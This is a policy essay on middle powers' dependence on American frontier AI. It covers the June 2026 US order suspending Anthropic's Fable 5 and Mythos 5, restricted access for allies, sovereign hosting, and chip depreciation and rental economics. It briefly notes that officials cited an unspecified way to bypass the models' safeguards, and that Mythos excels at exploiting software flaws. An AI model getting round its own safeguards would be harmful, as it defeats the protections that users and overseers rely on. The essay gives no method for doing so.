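None of the four classes of scenario covers a foreign supplier withdrawing its models. A middle power could add one in which its hospitals lose a hosted model overnight. The hospitals would need to switch to a stored model, which nobody could improvise without chips, a suitable model and software that staff had already tested. The method would show that this takes preparation. But the preparation costs far more than naming a lead agency, and deciding how much to spend on it requires estimating how likely a cut-off is, which the method was designed to avoid.

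Good evaluators help a country that has to buy its AI, because they can tell ministers whether a cheaper or older model would do. But when Anthropic suspended two models for all users in June 2026, British companies lost access even though Britain has one of the best-funded evaluation institutes in the world. Evaluation also depends on access. Sarma and colleagues want governments to test models for dangerous capabilities before they go on sale, which requires the developers' cooperation. They are writing mainly for the United States, whose government has authority over most of those developers. Other governments have to rely much more on the companies' goodwill.

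Negele and colleagues leave the hardest choices for the report they propose. These include whether Europe needs its own frontier models, how much computing power it should have, and which uses of AI require full European control. Advocates of building, buying and adopting already disagree about these questions.

Daan Juijn, one of the two lead authors, has since taken a position on at least one of them. *Europe 2031*, a scenario he co-wrote, proposed in June 2026 that Europe build data centres with the large American cloud companies in return for guarantees of access and sovereignty. He would prefer European owners but no longer thinks that feasible, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction on AI*. The proposal resembles Leicht's exchange of data centre sites for access. Since a large data centre normally takes 18 to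 24 months to build, a government that wants one running at the start of 2029 has to commit by early 2027, whatever its indicators show by then.

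## Can a government rely on AI it does not control?

A country that imports AI needs a developer willing to sell and a foreign government willing to allow the sale. Until June 2026, most buyers worried only about the developer. The US government had restricted exports of the chips used to train AI but had never applied export controls to a model, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

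### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber defence programme, could use it.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

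The letter came from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models, with penalties for non-compliance, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that the finding did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with clear and fair procedures for doing so.

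An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official expected the models to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

That forecast was about right. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 went back only to the approved American organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including foreign ones. Cyber defenders in partner countries, whom the order had cut off (Chatham House, *The US government's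 latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026), had to keep waiting.

Anthropic also promised that before releasing any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, it would give designated officials access to the model and its safeguards. It would assign staff and computing power to help them test it, and tell them quickly about serious ways around the safeguards. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, Axios reported in July.

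Most foreign customers lost little, because Fable 5 was three days old and they could go back to an earlier model. No hospital or tax office could have reorganised its work around Fable 5 in that time. Cyber defenders lost more, because by Anthropic's account no other model was as good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The episode shows that Washington can switch off a frontier model overnight, but it is little guide to the damage a shutdown would do after a year of daily use.

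### Gold Eagle

While Anthropic's models were off, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

Until then, the developers had chosen who got their most sensitive models early. Anthropic picked the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which government and industry deal with software vulnerabilities. Sources told the broadcaster CNBC that it would go much further, acting as a central government body with authority over which partners get new models, according to Quartz (2026). Constantin reports that the Glasswing and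 Daybreak partner lists now need government approval.

The White House disputes this and calls participation voluntary. An official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, in a report ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

That may be legally accurate. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review of new models rather than a licensing system. But Anthropic had received an export-control letter after turning down a request to pause a release. Every developer the White House has approached since then knows this and may find it hard to refuse.

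More practically, foreign governments can't read the rules. In early August the leading American developers accepted a framework for government review of their models. The administration decided not to publish it, and Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covered, what thresholds it used or who the "trusted partners" with early access were. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as one. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still secret in September.

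A strict public rule would be easier for allies to plan around than no rule. If the US government announced that allies would get each restricted model 90 days after American organisations, an ally's cyber agency could plan for three months of weaker defences. Without a rule, the agency can't tell whether it will wait a week or a year, or what it could do to shorten the wait.

### What allies could get

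Before the order, foreign access to Anthropic's strongest cyber model was growing. In April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that the company planned to offer the first version, Mythos Preview, to British banks within a week. Anthropic later announced that Glasswing would add about 150 organisations in over fifteen countries. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported in May that, as early as the spring, the White House had opposed an Anthropic plan to widen access.

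Since then, allies have had the same access as Americans to models on general sale, but not to the restricted ones.

| Date (2026) | Model | American organisations | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None, after Anthropic's shutdown | None |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 | None |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | General sale | General sale |
| September | Mythos 5 | Approved partners | The EU's cybersecurity agency starts testing |
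| September | Mythos 5.1 | Approved partners | None at launch, and no early test by Britain's AI Security Institute |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Public release | Public release, after a test by the British institute |

By the time the EU's agency got Mythos 5, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, which the agency could not use.

Britain's case is more surprising, because developers had for years given its AI Security Institute their models before release. Mythos 5.1 was the first major model they withheld, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no explanation at the time. The likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A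 British official confirmed the report. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an American official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The request is about who goes first, so it does not rule out British testing. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. But if the American review takes up most of the time before a launch, British testers may have too little time to find anything, or may get the model only after the launch.

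The newest version, Mythos 5.2, is available to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That group is wider, at least by profession, than the American organisations that got Mythos 5.1, but this does not show how easily a foreign hospital or ministry can get access.

### What allies said and what they spent

The sharpest official reaction came from the French government's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, which called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch", Fried reports in *Who Governs the Machine?*. The European Commission responded more mildly. It said it wanted more talks with Anthropic about Mythos and sent a delegation to Washington to prepare a dialogue on technology, but insisted that European laws were not up for negotiation. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios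 that strategic partners should help design such controls instead of having them imposed.

Britain did not criticise Anthropic over Mythos 5.1. A government spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with the company and pointed to the GPT-6 Astra test. A government that hopes to regain access has little reason to criticise the developer publicly.

Allied governments also moved closer to Washington. The EU and several European governments joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance in late June, while the controls were still in force. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian developer Cohere, told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica, use American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't".

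The order's effect on their spending is harder to judge. Britain's £1.1 billion hardware plan dates from June, the EU's call for gigafactory bids from July, and the seven-country research laboratory, with its first €1 billion or so, from December. But governments take many months to prepare programmes like these, and Britain and the EU had been discussing public computing long before Fable 5 was switched off. The order may have made the spending easier to defend in parliament, but it did not lead anyone to fund the $500 billion laboratory that Leicht priced, the only one of these projects designed to replace the American frontier models.

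Rival developers reacted faster. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own machines. Rio de Janeiro's city government followed a day later with an open model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promoted a new model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard all three as responses to the order. The order may well have affected the timing and the advertising, but training a frontier-class model takes longer than a day, so the work must have started earlier.

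### An accident or a policy?

Some governments treat the June order as a domestic security measure that hurt allies by accident. Others see it as the beginning of graded access, in which the American government decides how good an AI each country may use.

Several facts support the accident theory. The official who spoke to Axios described a worry about American systems. Americans lost both models too, and even parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, lost Mythos 5 after the White House set limits on it (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). A government trying to ration AI among its allies would be unlikely to start by cutting off parts of its own intelligence service. Within a week of the order, Lutnick was also holding meetings alongside the G7 summit about widening access to advanced models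 (Axios, *Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026).

The order probably distinguished by nationality because officials chose to use export controls. These regulate what reaches foreigners, so using them against a suspected flaw in a product will cut off foreigners whatever the officials' motive. This should give importers little comfort, because officials can still use export controls and now know that they work within hours.

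The speed of the reversal also suggests an accident, and American companies' interests help explain why it was so quick. Their revenue depends on customers around the world. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would not like the government being able to turn off its products at will. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly warned against abandoning the strategy of promoting innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

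Graylin and Rosenwasser make the most detailed case that such orders harm the United States. They report that on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have happened before June, so it measures how easily customers could leave, not how many left because of the order. OpenRouter's users had also already chosen to shop around. Their point about staff is more direct, since up to 70 per cent of technical employees at the leading American laboratories were born abroad. Many may since have become citizens, but an order that locks even a quarter of a company's engineers out of its best model would slow its work immediately.

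The terms of the reversal suggest otherwise. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Washington ended the month with more influence over future releases than it had at the start. The White House had also resisted wider access to Mythos before anyone reported a problem with Fable 5's safeguards, so that problem cannot fully explain the controls. In September, an official described the American right to go first as settled policy.

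Chicago Policy Review describes a possible future of "export-grade intelligence", in which Washington would give each country a different version of the same American AI system. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers for access to chips, and this approach would do the same for capabilities. The nearest precedent is the arms trade, in which the United States sometimes keeps the best equipment for itself and sells its allies a simpler version.

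Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggest that making a separate export version of a model would be technically easy. They are one model with two sets of safeguards, and Anthropic could presumably make a third set for export without training anything new. So far, neither the government nor any developer appears to have done this for a model on general sale. Allies have instead faced delays in getting a handful of models that are unusually good at hacking.

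The two theories therefore fit different events. The cut-off of Fable 5 looks like an accident, while the slower release of Mythos to allies looks like a policy, although a narrow one. A ministry that wants AI for schools, courts and tax offices should plan for rare interruptions that might last weeks, though one incident is far too few to estimate how rare. A cyber agency should assume that American agencies will have better tools for months at a time, and that its government will have to negotiate for access to each new tool.

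The policy could widen. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come", and thinks no British AI strategy should rely on the Security Institute for more than two years. But commercial interests limit how far Washington can go. If it restricted ordinary models as it restricts Mythos, American companies would lose foreign customers to cheaper Chinese models, and the United States would lose the influence it gains from supplying other countries.

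Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent safety testing compulsory, because an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". Britain could in principle ban the sale of any model that its institute hasn't tested. But the White House might tell a company not to hand over its model for testing, and British customers would then go without it. Compulsory testing works best for a country whose market the developer needs, and it protects a middle power least when Washington objects.

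Chicago Policy Review instead recommends that allies negotiate a written framework with the United States. The framework would need to specify what determines each country's level of capability, when Washington may restrict it, and what protects an ally from sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common security standards, report incidents and limit who else could use the models. The framework would be worth having even if Washington kept the right to cut off supply in an emergency, because most of the present harm comes from not knowing the rules. It is less clear why Washington would agree, since vague rules do it little harm and let it decide each case as it likes.

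### The Pentagon's own access problem

A country that built a frontier developer would no longer depend on Washington, but it could still be left without the model it wanted. This happened to the American military after a dispute with Anthropic that began months before the June order.

In July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier developer authorised to run its models on classified government networks. According to Fried, the Pentagon accepted the company's restrictions, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. In early 2026 the Pentagon sought to renegotiate so that it could use the models for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused.

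On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving most of them six months. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously kept for firms suspected of links to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors then had to certify that they were not using Anthropic's model Claude in Pentagon work. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the designation in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it. After the June order, Fried still described Anthropic as shut out of new Pentagon contracts, though it continued to serve other agencies.

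The Pentagon could have kept Claude on the terms it had signed but chose to go without it, whereas foreign customers were cut off in June. The government's practice also didn't always match its orders. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos in the spring despite the dispute, according to The Next Web.

Fried thinks the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was more about control than ethics. Phrases such as "autonomous weapon" are vague, and the Pentagon did not want a company to decide in the middle of a war whether an operation fell under one of them. If an army used several suppliers, one supplier's terms might also allow an operation that another's forbade. Anthropic holds that a developer cannot disclaim responsibility for what its customers do. Both concerns would arise with a developer in Paris or Tokyo. Public ownership, as in Leicht's plan, would give ministers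 more say, but it would not by itself settle who interprets the contract.

The US government also found it much easier to stop a model than to obtain one. It took Fable 5 off the market in a single evening, but months of pressure did not get it unrestricted access to Claude. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers because it had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. A middle power with several American suppliers can also switch if one of them objects to a particular use, but switching between them doesn't help if the US government objects.

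### Would a data centre at home have helped?

Many governments have responded to the risk of a cut-off by asking for AI that runs on their own soil, and American companies sell it. In July 2026 researchers at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI examined such "sovereign" offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. They found that the offers often change the form of a country's dependence on American technology without reducing it (Chang, 2026, *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*). The buyer gets more control over where its data is and which country's law applies to it, but not over the underlying technology.

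The June order applied to any location outside the United States and to foreign nationals anywhere, so an American developer running Fable 5 in a data centre in Frankfurt would have had to switch it off there too. The table shows how the order would probably have affected the common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Effect of the June order | What the country would still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| An American developer runs its own model in a local data centre | The service stops | The developer and the US government |
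| A local operator holds a licensed copy of an American model | The copy could physically keep running, but using it might be illegal, and updates would stop | The developer's updates and American tolerance |
| An American cloud company runs an open-weight model locally | No effect, though an order against the cloud company could stop it | The cloud company and the US government |
| A local operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines | No effect | Replacement chips, and whoever releases the next model |
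| A local operator runs a model from a domestic developer | No effect | Replacement chips, and the developer's ability to keep up |

In June, it mattered far more which company or country controlled the model than where the chips were. Local hosting still keeps sensitive records under national law, and it protects local customers from rationing if the contract reserves capacity for them. A government that owns the machines can also load another model onto them, whereas one that rents a complete service has to find both a model and the chips to run it.

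Arrangements that would survive an American order to cut off access also carry political risks. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and an article in Chicago Policy Review predicts that dependence on China would be deeper and harder to contest than dependence on the United States. This is more persuasive for models hosted by a Chinese company than for models a ministry has downloaded, which it can keep using at least until it needs a newer version.

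Before paying extra for a sovereign service, a government could ask the seller whether the service would still have worked on 13 June 2026, the morning after the order. If not, the government may be buying better data protection at a reasonable price, but it should not count the contract as protection against a cut-off.

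## Do early public investments in computing keep their value?

Owning computers gives a government some protection against losing access to computing, but newer chips may make those computers obsolete within a few years. How much a country loses by buying too early depends on what it buys, because the chips in an AI cluster may last five years while the power lines that supply it last for decades.

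| What the money buys | How long it lasts | What it is worth if AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Two to nine years, depending on whom you ask | Other users may rent or buy them, at prices that change quickly |
| Buildings and cooling | Decades for the building, less for the cooling | Another data centre can use them if the location is good |
| Grid connections and power plants | Several decades | Factories, homes and electric cars can use the power if they are nearby |
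| A trained model | Indefinitely, but most customers move on within months | Little commercially, though it can still do routine work |
| Skilled people | A career, if they stay | Nearly every AI policy needs them |

### How long chips stay useful

AI chips usually lose their value before they wear out. *On GPU Depreciation*, by Ornn, a company that sells chip-price data, attributes most of the decline to newer technology. Chip owners and the investors who bet against them disagree about how fast chips lose value. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, puts the useful life of his company's chips and servers at five to six years. Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the American housing crash, puts it at two or three, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a technical reason to expect a short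 life. Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as the H100, which went on sale in 2022, so a company with three-year-old chips may be unable to match a rival's costs.

Old chips have nevertheless stayed in service much longer than Burry estimated. Ornn notes that Microsoft withdrew several early chips from its cloud seven to nine years after their launch. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, has signed contracts into 2029 for the A100, a chip from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

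A chip can work for nine years and still lose almost all of its resale value. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked second-hand prices up to March 2026. The V100, which cost $10,000 at its launch in 2018, sold for $60, and one version of the A100 fell from $12,000 to $1,900. The H100 still sold for $18,500, about 58 per cent of its 2024 list price of roughly $32,000. Chips seem to keep their value for the first few years and then lose it at an increasing rate.

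The researchers also built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s and ran it for a year. At March 2026 prices it would cost about $22,000. Running a mid-sized open-weight model, it produced over three times as much text per dollar spent on chips as a new B200 system. But it used far more electricity, so it makes economic sense only where power is cheap. A government might still want such a cluster as an emergency reserve, because hospitals that lost a hosted model for two weeks would care much more about having a working substitute than about its electricity bill.

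Lenders are also betting that chips will last. In August 2026 CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, but the customer contracts backing it average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). In the loan's last two years, repayment depends on finding new customers for old chips. A government that rents chips for three years leaves this risk with the owner and its lenders.

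### Rents rose for a year, then fell

Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Rents rose because demand grew faster than supply, although most of the industry had expected them to fall as Nvidia's more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that the cloud price of an H100 was $3.28 an hour in early September, 22 per cent more than a month before. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, cost $6.75 an hour.

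Rental prices did not rise for all older chips. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), the typical advertised price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while that of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of the rise may reflect more expensive models joining the newest group. Advertised prices can also be higher than what renters pay. In mid-October, H100s were advertised at $3.53 an hour, but an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A finance ministry that used advertised prices to estimate its cluster's earnings would have overestimated them by nearly 30 per cent.

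In November, however, contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell by 10 per cent, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to SemiAnalysis data in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) relays a report that rents on some multi-year contracts fell much further, by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. Anthropic was also reportedly not renewing its rental of about 50,000 H200s, an older chip, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026).

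New American export rules contributed to the fall. They had put about 300 megawatts of computing capacity, previously rented to customers abroad, back on the market, 华尔街见闻 reports. American customers got cheaper chips because foreign customers could no longer use them. This matters especially to middle powers, because a government that rents from an American company avoids the loss in resale value but can lose access to the chips as suddenly as it can lose a hosted model.

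Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips, replied that rents are falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips with slow connections but still rising for large clusters with fast connections. He has an interest in high rents, but he was also trying to rent chips from others at the time. If he is right, the small regional sites that governments need to run public services may be harder to resell than a large training cluster.

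### What a €10 billion cluster is worth after three years

Cao and colleagues price a system of eight B200 chips at about $600,000, or $75,000 a chip. Leicht's plan for a middle-power laboratory allows $92,000 to $100,000 per installed chip, including the building. Servers therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the cost, so a €10 billion cluster is about €8 billion of servers and €2 billion of buildings, cooling and power connections. If the buildings, cooling and power connections last 20 years and lose value evenly, they are worth €1.7 billion after three years.

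The servers' value depends on the market. The first assumption is that chips stay scarce and the servers keep 58 per cent of their price, as the H100 had done by March 2026. This is generous, because the H100 figure is a second-hand price as a share of a list price from only about two years earlier.

The second assumption is that rents follow Ornn's estimates for the B200 and that the servers are worth nothing after five years. In Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, rent averages 69.1 per cent of the one-month price on a three-year contract and 53.8 per cent on a five-year contract. If a year's rent at the one-month price is 100, the chip earns about 207 over three years and 269 over five, so the last two years bring in only 62, or 23 per cent of the five-year total.

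| | Chips stay scarce | Rents fall as Ornn estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, bought for €8 billion | €4.6 billion | €1.8 billion |
| Site, built for €2 billion | €1.7 billion | €1.7 billion |
| **Value after three years** | **€6.3 billion** | **€3.5 billion** |
| Average loss per month | About €100 million | About €180 million |

The calculation leaves out interest and running costs, and Ornn's figures are estimates, not offers to trade. If Burry is right, the servers could be worth nothing after three years, leaving the government with only the site.

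These losses are a normal cost of business if people use the machines. At September's price of $6.75 an hour, a fully booked B200 would bring in about $59,000 a year before electricity and staff costs, which is more than half of its installed cost. An idle chip earns nothing and becomes obsolete just as quickly. If a completed €10 billion cluster waited six months for its grid connection, it would lose between €600 million and €1.1 billion in value before anyone could use it.

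### Models lose their customers, and teams lose their edge

A trained model does not wear out, but it quickly loses customers to rivals. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied weekly sales on OpenRouter between 2024 and 2026. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96 per cent within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share.

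Its revenue in dollars hardly changed, because the market grew about twelvefold over the same year. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models by changing a single line of code, while a large company that has tested one model thoroughly will switch more slowly. The pace also depended on the task. In programming, a model lost half its share in nine weeks, but in translation its share did not decline. A ministry could therefore keep using a two-year-old model for translation long after programmers had abandoned it, although nobody would pay much for that model.

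A developer's skill lasts longer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a company carries into its next models loses roughly 40 to 50 per cent of its value a year. If a state laboratory trained one model and then stopped, only 12 to 22 per cent of that capability would remain after three years. Funding a single national model is therefore among the riskiest early investments, unless the government is prepared to keep paying for new ones.

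Skilled people can move to other work when a project ends, which makes them a safer investment than the model they built. But a government can lose that investment if they move abroad, for example to California. Chatham House recommends sharing training and research facilities between countries, but warns that keeping talent is difficult.

### What public programmes have to show

Governments have announced large sums but have few results so far. South Korea announced $75 billion for sovereign AI in June 2025, according to Chatham House. Chatham House also expects it will take years to tell whether the EU's investment makes Europe more independent.

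The EU has two programmes. Its "AI factories" give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers, and it had chosen 19 factories by October 2025. They build partly on machines that scientists already use, which lowers the risk of idle chips. Jupiter, the German supercomputer, cost about €500 million and also runs climate models. The second programme, the gigafactories, is much larger and newer. The Commission announced it in February 2025, and the call for bids opened 17 months later, so it has no track record yet. The delay has also kept the EU from making the mistake of buying €10 billion worth of chips that were new in early 2025.

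Political changes can interrupt a programme, as they did in Britain. In 2023 the Conservative government promised an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. Labour shelved it in August 2024, along with £500 million for other AI computing, and revived it in June 2025 with up to £750 million. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine. The building could sit unused for ten months, but £800 million worth of chips would have lost value in that time. By contrast, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million, went from announcement to full operation in less than two years.

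China is the clearest example of computing capacity left idle. Companies and local governments there announced more than 500 AI data centres in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 per cent of the newly built capacity was unused. Many of the centres were built for training large models and were in remote regions with cheap power, but demand was shifting towards inference, which often has to run near its users. The shortage of 2026 may have filled some of them. The owners were right that demand for AI would grow, but they had bought the wrong kind of capacity for the demand that appeared first.

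### Three older bets

**France's Plan Calcul.** In the mid-1960s the United States refused to license exports of powerful computers that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme, and the American company General Electric bought control of France's largest computer maker. Charles de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which put several hundred million francs into a national champion called CII. The company began by selling American-designed machines under licence and relied heavily on public support. In 1975 the government decided to merge it with the French arm of the American company Honeywell.

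CII, the company set up under France's Plan Calcul, mostly made ordinary commercial computers, so it did little to replace the supercomputers that the United States had refused to sell. Middle powers risk the same mismatch if they lose access to a frontier model and respond by funding a data centre. The plan's most durable result was a research institute, now called Inria, which is still one of Europe's leading centres for computer science. The comparison has limits, because France could keep using the American computers it already had, while the supplier of a hosted AI model can cut off access immediately.

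Between 1982 and 1992 Japan's trade ministry spent more than $400 million on the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to develop computers that reasoned by formal logic. Ordinary chips improved so quickly that the specialised machines lost their advantage, and modern AI grew out of neural networks instead. The project trained many researchers, but Japanese companies had little use for its technology, and the ministry eventually gave the software away.

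Buying Nvidia chips is safer because they run many kinds of model and have a resale market. The Japanese experience is a better guide to the risk of funding one unusual chip or model design on a large scale. The Japanese project was also research, and research budgets are supposed to pay for some ideas that fail.

In 2020 the American programme Operation Warp Speed committed more than $10 billion to six Covid-19 vaccine candidates and paid for factories before trials had shown which vaccines worked. Two won authorisation in December 2020 and a third in February 2021. The other three never won American authorisation or came too late to make much difference there, but the successful ones saved so many lives that the failures hardly mattered. Some contracts also protected taxpayers. For example, the government would pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses only if the vaccine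 won authorisation and Pfizer delivered them.

In 2020, governments knew they urgently needed a Covid-19 vaccine, and trials could show within months whether one worked. But nobody can test in advance whether a data centre will be the right preparation for AGI. Governments can still copy the approach of backing several suppliers and paying mainly on delivery. The vaccines are also an example of countries losing access. In spring 2021, India restricted exports as its own cases surged, and the international COVAX scheme, which had relied heavily on an Indian manufacturer, ran short of doses.

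### When late buyers pay more

In early 2026, a government that suddenly needed AI chips would have had trouble renting any. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip, and that customers had already booked all the new capacity due to come online before August or September. Some customers were paying $14 an hour for a B200 on Amazon's cloud. SemiAnalysis helps customers find chips, so it saw the shortage firsthand, but it also benefits when people worry about shortages.

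Large AI developers and cloud companies can get chips more easily because they can raise money more easily, and they sign contracts for up to five years. For most of 2026 they took nearly all new capacity, and the market for contracts shorter than three years almost stopped, according to 华尔街见闻. By early December buyers could again reserve up to 20,000 GB300 chips for February 2027. That is close to the 27,500 chips Noetra plans to use in Japan, but far fewer than an EU gigafactory would need.

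Waiting can be expensive. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year would have cost about $149 million at the October 2025 price and $206 million five months later. Buying servers did not avoid rising prices, because memory was also scarce. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data centre operators delayed or abandoned projects.

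Memory was still scarce at the end of the year. The market research firm IDC estimated that supply agreements and AI orders had taken about half of available capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). Financing costs and data centre bottlenecks also held back demand for chips, 财联社 reports, so chip rents fell partly because companies had nowhere to put more chips. Chatham House considers it plausible that energy will be the main limit on AI by 2030. If so, a country with spare power and a finished building could buy chips when they are cheap, while others wait for a grid connection.

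A higher price per chip does not always mean a higher price for the work it does. Zhang and colleagues found that the cost of inference at a given level of quality fell by about 70 per cent a year. At that rate, work that costs €1 billion today would cost about €27 million in three years. Late buyers therefore lose little if they only want what today's models can do, but much more if they need the newest models, whose users keep demanding more computing power.

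### What loses least

A government could build only the €2 billion site now and decide about the servers in three years. If it does not need them then, the site will have lost about €300 million in value. If it does need them and their price has risen by 40 per cent, roughly as much as H100 rents rose in five months, it will pay €11.2 billion instead of €8 billion. The extra €3.2 billion is slightly less than the €3.4 billion in value that servers bought at the start would have lost even if chips stayed scarce, and the newer servers would probably be much faster.

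Buying servers early therefore makes sense mainly if the country has useful work for them during those three years, or if it expects to be unable to buy any later. In the first case, a government can start with as many chips as its hospitals, universities and ministries can use, and add more as use grows. In the second, it can pay suppliers to reserve capacity, although a reservation with an American company would still be subject to export controls. Leicht's much higher estimate of the cost of delay applies to a race for the frontier, in which the project also loses time it cannot recover.

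Power lines, permits and skilled staff are safer early investments because other projects can use them if the forecast is wrong. A power line to a remote site with no other customers is an exception, and some of China's empty data centres may have this problem. If a site is well placed and has a working grid connection, a government that decides not to install its own chips there could still offer it to an American developer in return for access to models.

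## What does it cost to be months behind the frontier?

A government that cannot get the newest American models can nearly always run something older. Losing access is an inconvenience if a model from a few months ago is good enough for the country's factories, courts and armed forces, but much worse if small gaps between models decide who wins a contract or who finds a software flaw first.

A country that is months behind the frontier loses out mainly on jobs that only the newest models can do. If an older model can already do a job, the country loses little by using it, and if no model can do the job yet, every country is equally badly off.

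### How far behind the alternatives are

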